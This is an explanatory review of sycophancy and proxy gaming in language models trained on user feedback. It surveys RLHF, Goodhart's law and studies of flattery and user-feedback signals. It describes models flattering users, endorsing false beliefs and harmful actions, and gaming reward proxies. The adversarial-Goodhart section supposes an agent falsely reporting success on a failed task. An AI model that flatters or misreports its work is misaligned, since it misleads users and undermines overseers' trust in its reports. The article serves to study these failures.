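# Sycophancy and proxy gaming in language models trained on user satisfaction and friction signals

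## Chat assistants, feedback and Goodhart's law

Sycophancy in language models means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is one form of proxy gaming, which occurs when a developer trains a system to score well on a measurable stand-in for what people want (a proxy), and the score rises while the thing people want doesn't improve or gets worse. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are at risk of both because the companies that run them can log whether users seemed pleased and train on that data. Satisfaction signals include a thumbs-up, a heart reaction, a word of thanks, an edit that the user keeps and a return visit. Friction signals include a complaint, a correction, a thumbs-down, a rephrased request and an abandoned task. Sycophancy drew wide public attention in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model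 that, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pre-training. It produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

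The difference comes from post-training, and the pattern for it dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described how they trained the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, in which the reward model scored the answers and no human labels were used. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

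A reward model is a second network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned assistant, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. People supply comparisons and not numbers, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

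Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%. Developers adjust the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The score therefore predicts approval, and an answer's truth affects it only as far as the people comparing answers noticed and cared about it.

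During reinforcement learning the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this loop ends in odd places: Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and extremely wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model π that maximises

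average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the new model's answers are on average under the new model than under the old one. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the model can move further from the old one to increase its reward.

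Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without any retraining. The assistant writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimization pressure. With N = 1 there is no selection, while with N in the thousands the chosen answer comes from the far tail of what the assistant can produce.

For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Advice about a business plan or a break-up can't be checked this way, so developers still have to score it with some prediction of human approval. In practice, companies combine several signals in training. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and notes that the relative weights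 affect the result.

### Annotators and users

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly captured the approval of their labellers and of the researchers who instructed them. A company that pays annotators can screen them, give them written guidelines and show them several answers to the same prompt. But annotators are usually judging a stranger's request. A user who asked for a spreadsheet formula, for example, has the spreadsheet and can see whether the formula works.

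That is one attraction of user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give others in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The feedback costs the company nothing and keeps arriving, so training could continue without manual labelling. It also serves the company's interest in keeping customers satisfied so that they come back, and it might allow the company to tailor answers to individuals. The paper is mostly about the drawbacks, such as that users like validation, tend to rate answers before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the assistant did.

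User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, by pressing a rating button or choosing between two answers shown side by side. The company infers implicit feedback from what users write or do next. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it depends on users bothering to give it. Implicit feedback accumulates with every conversation but needs interpretation, because a user who stops replying may have finished the job or given up. OpenAI uses both in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

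These signals are still useful. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a signal that is informative while a company only monitors it may become less informative once the company trains on it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down when an authority starts using it to steer events. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

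*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose the measured score M is the true quality G plus noise. Selecting the cases with the highest M then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In a chat log, the noise might be the user's mood. A company that keeps its hundred best-rated answers as training examples would then get some excellent answers and some ordinary ones that cheerful users rated highly.

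So far the damage is mild, because a higher score still means better quality, though less of it than the score suggests. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are not rare enough to ignore, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and choosing the highest score is harmful.

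In the *extremal* variant, optimisation moves the system outside the range in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed. Suppose that in last year's logs, answers with a friendly opening line were also more careful, and users thanked the assistant for them. No answer in those logs opened with a paragraph of praise. A reward model that has learned "friendlier is better" will extrapolate and score such answers even higher, without evidence that they are better or worse.

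*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. Agreement can work the same way. If users are right most of the time, good answers will mostly agree with them and mostly earn approval, because both follow from the user's belief being true. A model trained for agreement itself will also agree when the user is wrong.

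The *adversarial* variant requires a second party that influences the measure for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In a chat log, the second party can be the assistant. For example, if training has rewarded conversations without complaints, an assistant that fails to send an email might report success and be thanked by a user who cannot see the error. This doesn't require malice, only that training made such reports more likely. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) left the adversarial case out of its scaling laws because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, but warned that later models might be capable of it. Williams and colleagues have since produced the adversarial case with simulated users.

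### Two senses of sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant is someone who flatters the powerful for gain. Language model researchers mostly use "sycophancy" to describe a behaviour, without implying a motive, but they disagree about which behaviours count.

In the narrow sense, sycophancy is endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. Shapira and colleagues measure it on a set of prompts that convey a false belief, either stated outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied by the way the user frames a question. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief in prompt x, and 0 otherwise. A model's sycophancy is the average of A over those prompts and the model's answers to them. Mistakes that the model would make without any hint from the user do not count, since they are failures of competence.

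The broad sense also includes flattery, emotional validation and avoiding pushback, which may not involve any factual error. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A sycophantic answer protects the user's face too much. It may validate feelings that should be challenged, hedge when clear advice is needed, accept a doubtful premise, or side with whoever is telling the story. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have been pretending to a partner of two years to be unemployed. GPT-4o said it was not, and that the user's actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. To distinguish sycophancy from leniency, the researchers also gave 11 models both sides of the same quarrel. On average, the models told both parties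 they were in the right in 48% of cases.

Results depend on which definition of sycophancy is used. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that one benchmark, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly contradicting a correct answer to suit the user, and only one with models quietly lowering their standards to spare the user's sense of competence. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they were divided over whether a soft tone or withheld criticism counts as sycophancy.

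The broad sense of sycophancy is probably more important for training on user feedback, because a user can reward a flattering tone even when no factual belief is at stake. It is also much harder to score, because the right amount of reassurance depends on context, as Cheng and colleagues accept. A nervous new parent, for example, may need reassurance. A kind answer that still points out the flaw in a user's argument is not sycophantic, because it does not meet the condition "at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement".

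### The first measurements

In an early study from 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had simulated users state a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the subject. Large base models already tended to agree with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased this tendency nor removed it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested free-form answers from five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

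They then looked for a cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but any single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by at most six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. When they optimised against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling reduced others. Human preference data seemed to be one of several contributors to sycophancy.

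Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the puzzle left by Perez's result. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base to release, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects in conversation was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained version. This fits the suspicion about human approval but doesn't settle it, because post-training includes imitating written answers as well as learning from preferences.

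## What chat logs reveal about satisfaction and friction

A chat log records what users typed and clicked, and when. The company has to infer whether they were satisfied, mostly from the message that follows each answer. Researchers who have checked these inferences by hand have found many errors, and the users who leave feedback are not representative of all users.

### From log to label

Turning a log into training labels usually takes three steps. A program pairs each answer with the user's next message. A classifier labels that message as expressing satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and the program attaches the label to the answer. If the user replies "No, I said Tuesday", the previous answer becomes an example of what to avoid. The company can skip the classifier when users rate answers with buttons, because the rating already provides the label.

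Some classifiers are very simple. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes source code that Anthropic leaked by accident. According to the article, Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, appears to check prompts against a list of swear words, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". The detector in *TRACE* (2026) is more elaborate. A language model reads the full record of a session with an AI agent, including the agent's actions, and gives a verdict and a confidence score. Its prompt lists signs to look for, including thumbs-down ratings, failed tool calls, repetition, negative sentiment and users trying to repair a misunderstanding. A second component then looks for the cause in sessions that score above a threshold.

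Many answers never get a label, whichever classifier is used, because the user doesn't reply to them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from users who got free ChatGPT access in return for letting their chats be published. The user wrote only one message in 63% of the sampled conversations. The last answer in a longer conversation has no reply either. A label can also be attached to the wrong answer, for example when a user runs some code and complains about a function the assistant wrote three answers earlier.

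### What each signal can mean

Every signal has a usual reading, and each also has innocent or misleading explanations.

| Signal | Usual reading | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The answer was good | The user liked the tone, or rated the answer before trying it |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was bad | The answer was correct but unwelcome |
| Thanks or praise | The task succeeded | Politeness, or encouragement to go on with something improper |
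| Complaint or swearing | The assistant failed | A bad day, or a pasted error message |
| Correction | The answer contained an error | The user left something out of the request, or is wrong |
| Repeated or rephrased request | The answer missed the point | The user wants another version of something good |
| Request for clarification | The answer was incomplete | The answer made the user curious |
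| Kept edit | The work was useful | The user has not read it closely |
| Abandoned task | The user gave up | The user got what they needed, or ran out of time or credit |
| Long conversation | The user was engaged | The user was struggling |
| Return visit | The user values the assistant | Habit, an employer's orders, or an unfixed problem |

Abandoned sessions are hard to interpret. In a survey of developers who work with coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, which is friction in the ordinary sense. But 39% often hit a usage limit before finishing a task. In a log, both can look like a session that stops halfway. *TRACE* classes abandonment as an explicit signal, alongside the thumbs-down, though a user who closes a window hasn't stated a judgement.

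Corrections are ambiguous too. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts real sessions with coding agents by type of user, and the most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Yet a language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of 50 or higher. *SWE-chat* interprets this as evidence that agents generally fulfil users' requests. Many of the corrections were presumably a normal part of getting the job done.

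Kept edits seem to be a more reliable signal, because keeping code has consequences for the developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved versions of projects. Still, a developer can discard a draft that helped them settle on a design, and the code they keep may contain an undiscovered bug.

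A long conversation can be a good or bad sign, depending on the product. Some designers of social chatbots have counted long replies and long conversations as signs of success. But *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that, for a coding assistant used inside Google, conversations with negative sentiment were the longest, at about ten turns, compared with about six for positive and four for neutral ones.

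### Five kinds of feedback

Users often comment on an answer without anyone asking them to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided such comments into five categories. Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe and the assistant suggests minced beef. The user might respond in any of these ways:

- **Rephrasing:** "I'd like a lasagne recipe with no meat in it."
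- **Pointing out an error, with a correction:** "Beef isn't vegetarian. Use lentils."
- **Pointing out an error, without a correction:** "That's not vegetarian."
- **Asking for clarification:** "Is there a version without the beef?"
- **Praise:** "Perfect, thank you!" (from a user who hasn't read as far as the beef)

One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 bare objections and 9 instances of praise. All but the praise count as negative feedback. A second annotator reread part of the sample, and the two agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement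 and 1 is perfect).

The researchers then gave the category definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and prompted it to find the feedback. Of the 134 passages it marked, 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 58%. Mixtral often put feedback in the wrong category, but it never labeled praise as criticism or criticism as praise.

The categories were essential. When the prompt asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral marked 693 passages and none matched the human annotations. It often marked the user's original request, which can't be feedback because it comes before any answer. Asking for a confidence score didn't help either, because the model gave the top score more than 96% of the time.

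These noisy labels seem to have carried only a little useful information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 examples with positive feedback, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original base model in 78% of comparisons. When they used the same number of randomly chosen chats instead, the figure was 75%. Most of the gain seems to have come from showing a base model what chat answers look like, and choosing examples with positive feedback added perhaps three points.

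### Labelling every message

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the approach more strictly by labelling every user message after the first in 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They used the same five categories plus "no feedback". The earlier annotations covered only messages that contained feedback, so they couldn't be used to count false alarms across a whole conversation. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

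Feedback was very common, especially late in a conversation, and almost all of it was negative. In the LMSYS sample, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

The paper counts 85 of 86 messages as feedback, so the term covers much more than displeasure. One of its examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" This implies that the first plot lacked something, but it could also be the natural next step in a job that is going well. A company that treats every such message as a failure would penalise many decent answers.

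Liu and colleagues then tested an automatic detector, GPT-4o-mini with worked examples in its prompt. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it found 69% of the cases. On fully labelled conversations, where it had to identify which messages contained feedback, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%.

At those rates, the detector would find about 108 of 300 messages that contain feedback and miss the other 192. It would also raise about 69 false alarms, so a company that trusted it would have 177 labels, about 39% of them wrong.

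Even this is kinder to the detector than it deserves. According to the published error counts, 67% of the test messages contained feedback, so 300 messages with feedback come with about 147 without. The detector flagged 69 of those 147, or 47%, but only 36% of the messages that did contain feedback. Flagging messages at random would have given a higher precision. (The counts for the prompt used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues imply that 84% of messages contained feedback, so the exact gap is uncertain. But that prompt's precision, 76%, was also below its own chance level.)

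Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity scorer to compare three groups of 1,000 user prompts from each dataset: prompts whose answers earned praise, prompts whose answers earned criticism, and random prompts. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to persuade it to break its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it. Training on such praise would reward a model for complying with these requests.

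Refusals accounted for little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before criticism. Most criticism was apparently about the quality of the answer, which makes criticism more promising than praise for training.

The researchers tried to use users' criticism to train models. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers. In one version GPT-4o-mini was given the user's complaint, and in another it answered from scratch. A control set used randomly chosen requests. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer and harder WildBench questions taken from real conversations.

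Training on answers that took account of the complaint produced higher MT-Bench scores than the random control in three of four comparisons, but lower WildBench scores in all four. In the worst case, Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on WildChat complaints and 56.2 after training on random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already make clear what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the instructions less closely. They also tried a simpler method that only pushes a model towards answers that earned praise and away from those that earned criticism. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3, though Mistral improved a little on both.

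Chat logs cast doubt on the common assumption that when a user rephrases a request, the second answer is better than the first and the pair can be used for training. In LMSYS conversations with negative feedback, a reward model given the user's complaint scored the second answer higher only 58% of the time. In WildChat, where the assistant was a GPT model, the figure was 74%.

### Newer detectors

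Nam and colleagues had the narrower aim of picking out conversations worth a closer look. They studied about 36,000 turns from nine weeks of 2025 logs for 372 randomly chosen Google developers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rated the sentiment of each prompt that followed an answer on a five-point scale. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as angry, so whenever it rated a prompt as negative, a second step extracted the developer's own words and rated only those.

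About 7% of all turns were automatically rated negative and 1% positive, while developers pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only 0.6%. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the automatic ratings matched their labels in 75% of cases overall and 85% for the negative class. That is much better than Liu and colleagues' detector did, but the task was easier, because the sentiment in "This doesn't work, fix it now" is more obvious than in a polite request for a missing axis label.

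Both of these tests compare a machine's reading with a third party's. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used labels from users who had gone through their own ChatGPT conversations and marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The English data consisted of 107 dialogues with 824 user messages, 17.8% of which came directly after a dissatisfying answer. The researchers tested whether a detector could pick out those messages, even when the user had said nothing negative.

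The researchers scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best detector, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1, which was given instructions but not trained for the task, scored 25.9% when given only the user's message and 19.9% when also given the assistant's answer. The extra context seems to have led it to treat a change of subject as a sign of annoyance. A stronger model is therefore not enough to solve the problem, at least when the user hasn't stated their dissatisfaction.

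Two of their examples show how misleading a user's words can be. An English-speaking user who had just received ten more unusual uses for a brick replied "5 more", which sounds enthusiastic, but the user had marked the list as dissatisfying. A Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television broadcast in mind, which is clearly a correction, but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

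Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some detectors in English, for example by showing that someone had suddenly become terse. It did not consistently help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. The samples in those languages had only 6 to 26 dialogues each, so this is only a hint that a detector developed on English logs may misclassify messages from users who write in other languages.

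### Who gives feedback and who leaves

Users rarely give explicit feedback. The developers in Nam and colleagues' study rated answers in about 120 of 6,300 conversations, and heart reactions in Meta's apps are also rare. Labels that classifiers extract from messages cover more users, but whether those users seem pleased depends heavily on the setting and on what the classifier counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their extractor over all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and got about 15 negative examples for every positive one. They point out that users may get a better answer by correcting a model but gain little by thanking it. At Google, the ratio of negative to positive was about seven to one. In ChatGPT's logs, however, an automated classifier counted more than four good interactions for every bad one by July 2025.

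It isn't clear how reliable the ChatGPT figure is. To check that classifier, people judged the quality of interactions in 149 WildChat conversations, but they barely agreed with each other. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports their kappa as 0.13.

Users also complain more readily about some subjects than others. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in their 100,000 conversations, and it found them in 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and tend to know enough to dispute it. Creative writing was more closely associated with what Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, in which a plausible answer serves a different goal from the user's and nobody mentions it.

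The 79% includes conversations in which the user wrote a single message and left, with no chance to complain in the conversation. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were silent. Also, a language model judged which conversations had failed, and nobody asked the users. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when both worked from the same short summary of each conversation, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Even so, half is a large share to miss, and training on complaints would teach a model more about failures in programming than in fiction writing.

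Some dissatisfied users also stop using the assistant altogether, so they no longer contribute friction signals. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose prompts were more negative over four weeks were less likely to use the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was weak (0.15), and many other things affect whether a developer keeps using a tool.

### Trends and single answers

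A detector that is often wrong about individual messages can still track a trend. Let p be the true share of messages that express dissatisfaction, r the detector's recall, and f the share of other messages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

q = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a detector flags 60% of dissatisfied messages (r) and 5% of all others (f). If 10% of messages express dissatisfaction under one release of an assistant and 14% under the next, the flagged share rises from 10.5% to 12.7%. With 100,000 messages per release, chance variation is only about a tenth of a percentage point. The company can therefore be confident that something got worse, even though a third of the flags in the second release are false and the detector missed 40% of the dissatisfied messages.

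This works only if r is larger than f and both stay the same from one release to the next. The detector that Liu and colleagues tested has an r of 36% and an f of 47%, so it would raise fewer flags as feedback became more common. If a new release makes mistakes harder to notice, r drops and the release looks like an improvement.

In Alex Kim's reading of the leaked Claude Code source, its frustration detector measures whether the rate of frustration is rising or falling across releases and has no effect on how the model responds. Kim, an independent developer, gave this account to Scientific American. Nam and colleagues recommend their sentiment scores as a filter that helps people find conversations to read, and warn against using them as a standalone metric. If the filter picks out a harmless conversation, someone loses a few minutes reading it.

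Labeling errors matter more in training, because each label raises or lowers the probability of a particular answer and usually nobody reads the conversation first. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But jailbreakers repeatedly praise compliance, and users who believe a wrong answer may well thank the assistant for it, so these errors add up. Nam and colleagues also suggest using their scores to select training data. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, commenting on the Claude Code leak, warned that a signal collected for one purpose can end up in other parts of a product.

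## Why people approve of agreement

Training on user feedback pushes an assistant towards sycophancy if users give higher ratings to answers that take their side. Experiments and the ratings of one widely used assistant both suggest that they do, at least when they want personal advice. The preference looks stronger or weaker depending on what the agreeable answer is compared with.

### Models and human advisers

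Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, compared 11 language models with human advisers. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a professional columnist or from the forum site Reddit. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer, human or machine, explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly objected to it, or did neither. The researchers' main measure is the action endorsement rate:

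endorsements / (endorsements + objections).

Answers that took no clear side drop out of the calculation.

The human rate was 39%. The paper's abstract gives the models' rate as 49% higher, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* likewise has a model "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user. But The Decoder, describing the paper's chart, gives each model's lead over humans in percentage points. Percentage points are correct. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed the counts for each model, and the 11 rates average 87%. That is 48 points above the human rate, or 2.2 times as high. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only 58%, and even the lowest-scoring model reached 77%. (The headline figure of 49 may be an average over the paper's three sets of prompts, which gave 48, 51 and 47.)

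The gap is smaller when neutral answers are included. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of answers took no clear side, compared with 68% of human answers. By the preprint's counts, models endorsed the user's action in about 25% of all their answers and objected in 3%, while people endorsed it in 12% and objected in 19%. So much of the difference comes from how rarely models told users they were wrong.

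The second set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. A reader replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. The 51% is hard to interpret because random guessing would also have cleared about half the posters. ELEPHANT's method of giving a model both sides of the same quarrel better tests whether it favours whoever is asking.

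The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

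### How much agreement raises ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants read one of four dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined having written it. Readers of the forum had blamed all four posters, while GPT-4o's answers had cleared them. Each participant saw either GPT-4o's approving answer or a rewritten version that blamed the poster.

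In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified, and told both to be polite and empathetic.

The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

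| Outcome | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Imagined dilemma (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
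| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to make amends combines three statements, about apologising, improving the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

Approval raised people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the assistant. In the live chat, it improved the quality rating by about 9%, or about half a point. The disapproving assistant must therefore have averaged roughly 5 out of 7, a fairly good rating given that it had spent eight rounds telling people they had behaved unacceptably.

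The disapproving version is also an odd baseline. It condemned whatever the user had done, although the researchers had deliberately asked for conflicts in which either party could reasonably be defended. Some participants presumably rated it lower because it was wrong. The experiments had no neutral version because people in earlier tests often took neutral answers as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, in random order and without labels, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They showed a clear preference for the sycophantic assistant, which 54.6% chose,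 compared with the 33% expected by chance, but a large minority chose one of the other two.

The neutral comparison also makes some of the harm look less certain. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other party no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with the sycophantic assistant than after one with the neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different things, but part of their large effect on participants' belief in being right may have come from the disapproving assistant lowering that belief.

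A company deciding how to train its next model makes a different comparison, between its current assistant and a more flattering one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) comes close to this. Its participants discussed topics with an ordinary assistant or with an objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic persona. Average satisfaction was 4.41 for the ordinary assistant and 3.76 for the objective persona, which scored significantly lower than all the others. But neither sycophantic persona averaged higher than the ordinary assistant on satisfaction or trust. Conversations were about equally long in every group.

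People in that study disliked getting less agreement than usual, but they did not favor getting more. One possible reason is that obvious flattery sounds insincere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the assistant was also very friendly. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker effect, in which approval raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the answer had a friendly tone.

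### Ratings of Claude

Participants in experiments are paid, and most met the assistant only once. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of leaving users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values.

They distinguished three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion includes cases where Claude confirms a user's false belief, such as that colleagues and intelligence agencies are conspiring against them. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude make a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is "toxic". In action distortion, the user lets Claude make a decision or do something personal, such as write a break-up message. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion. The other two kinds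 involve the user deferring to Claude more than Claude agreeing with the user.

To estimate how common these are, the researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, and the severe forms of the other two were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The classifier came within one severity level of human labels more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard because there are only four levels.

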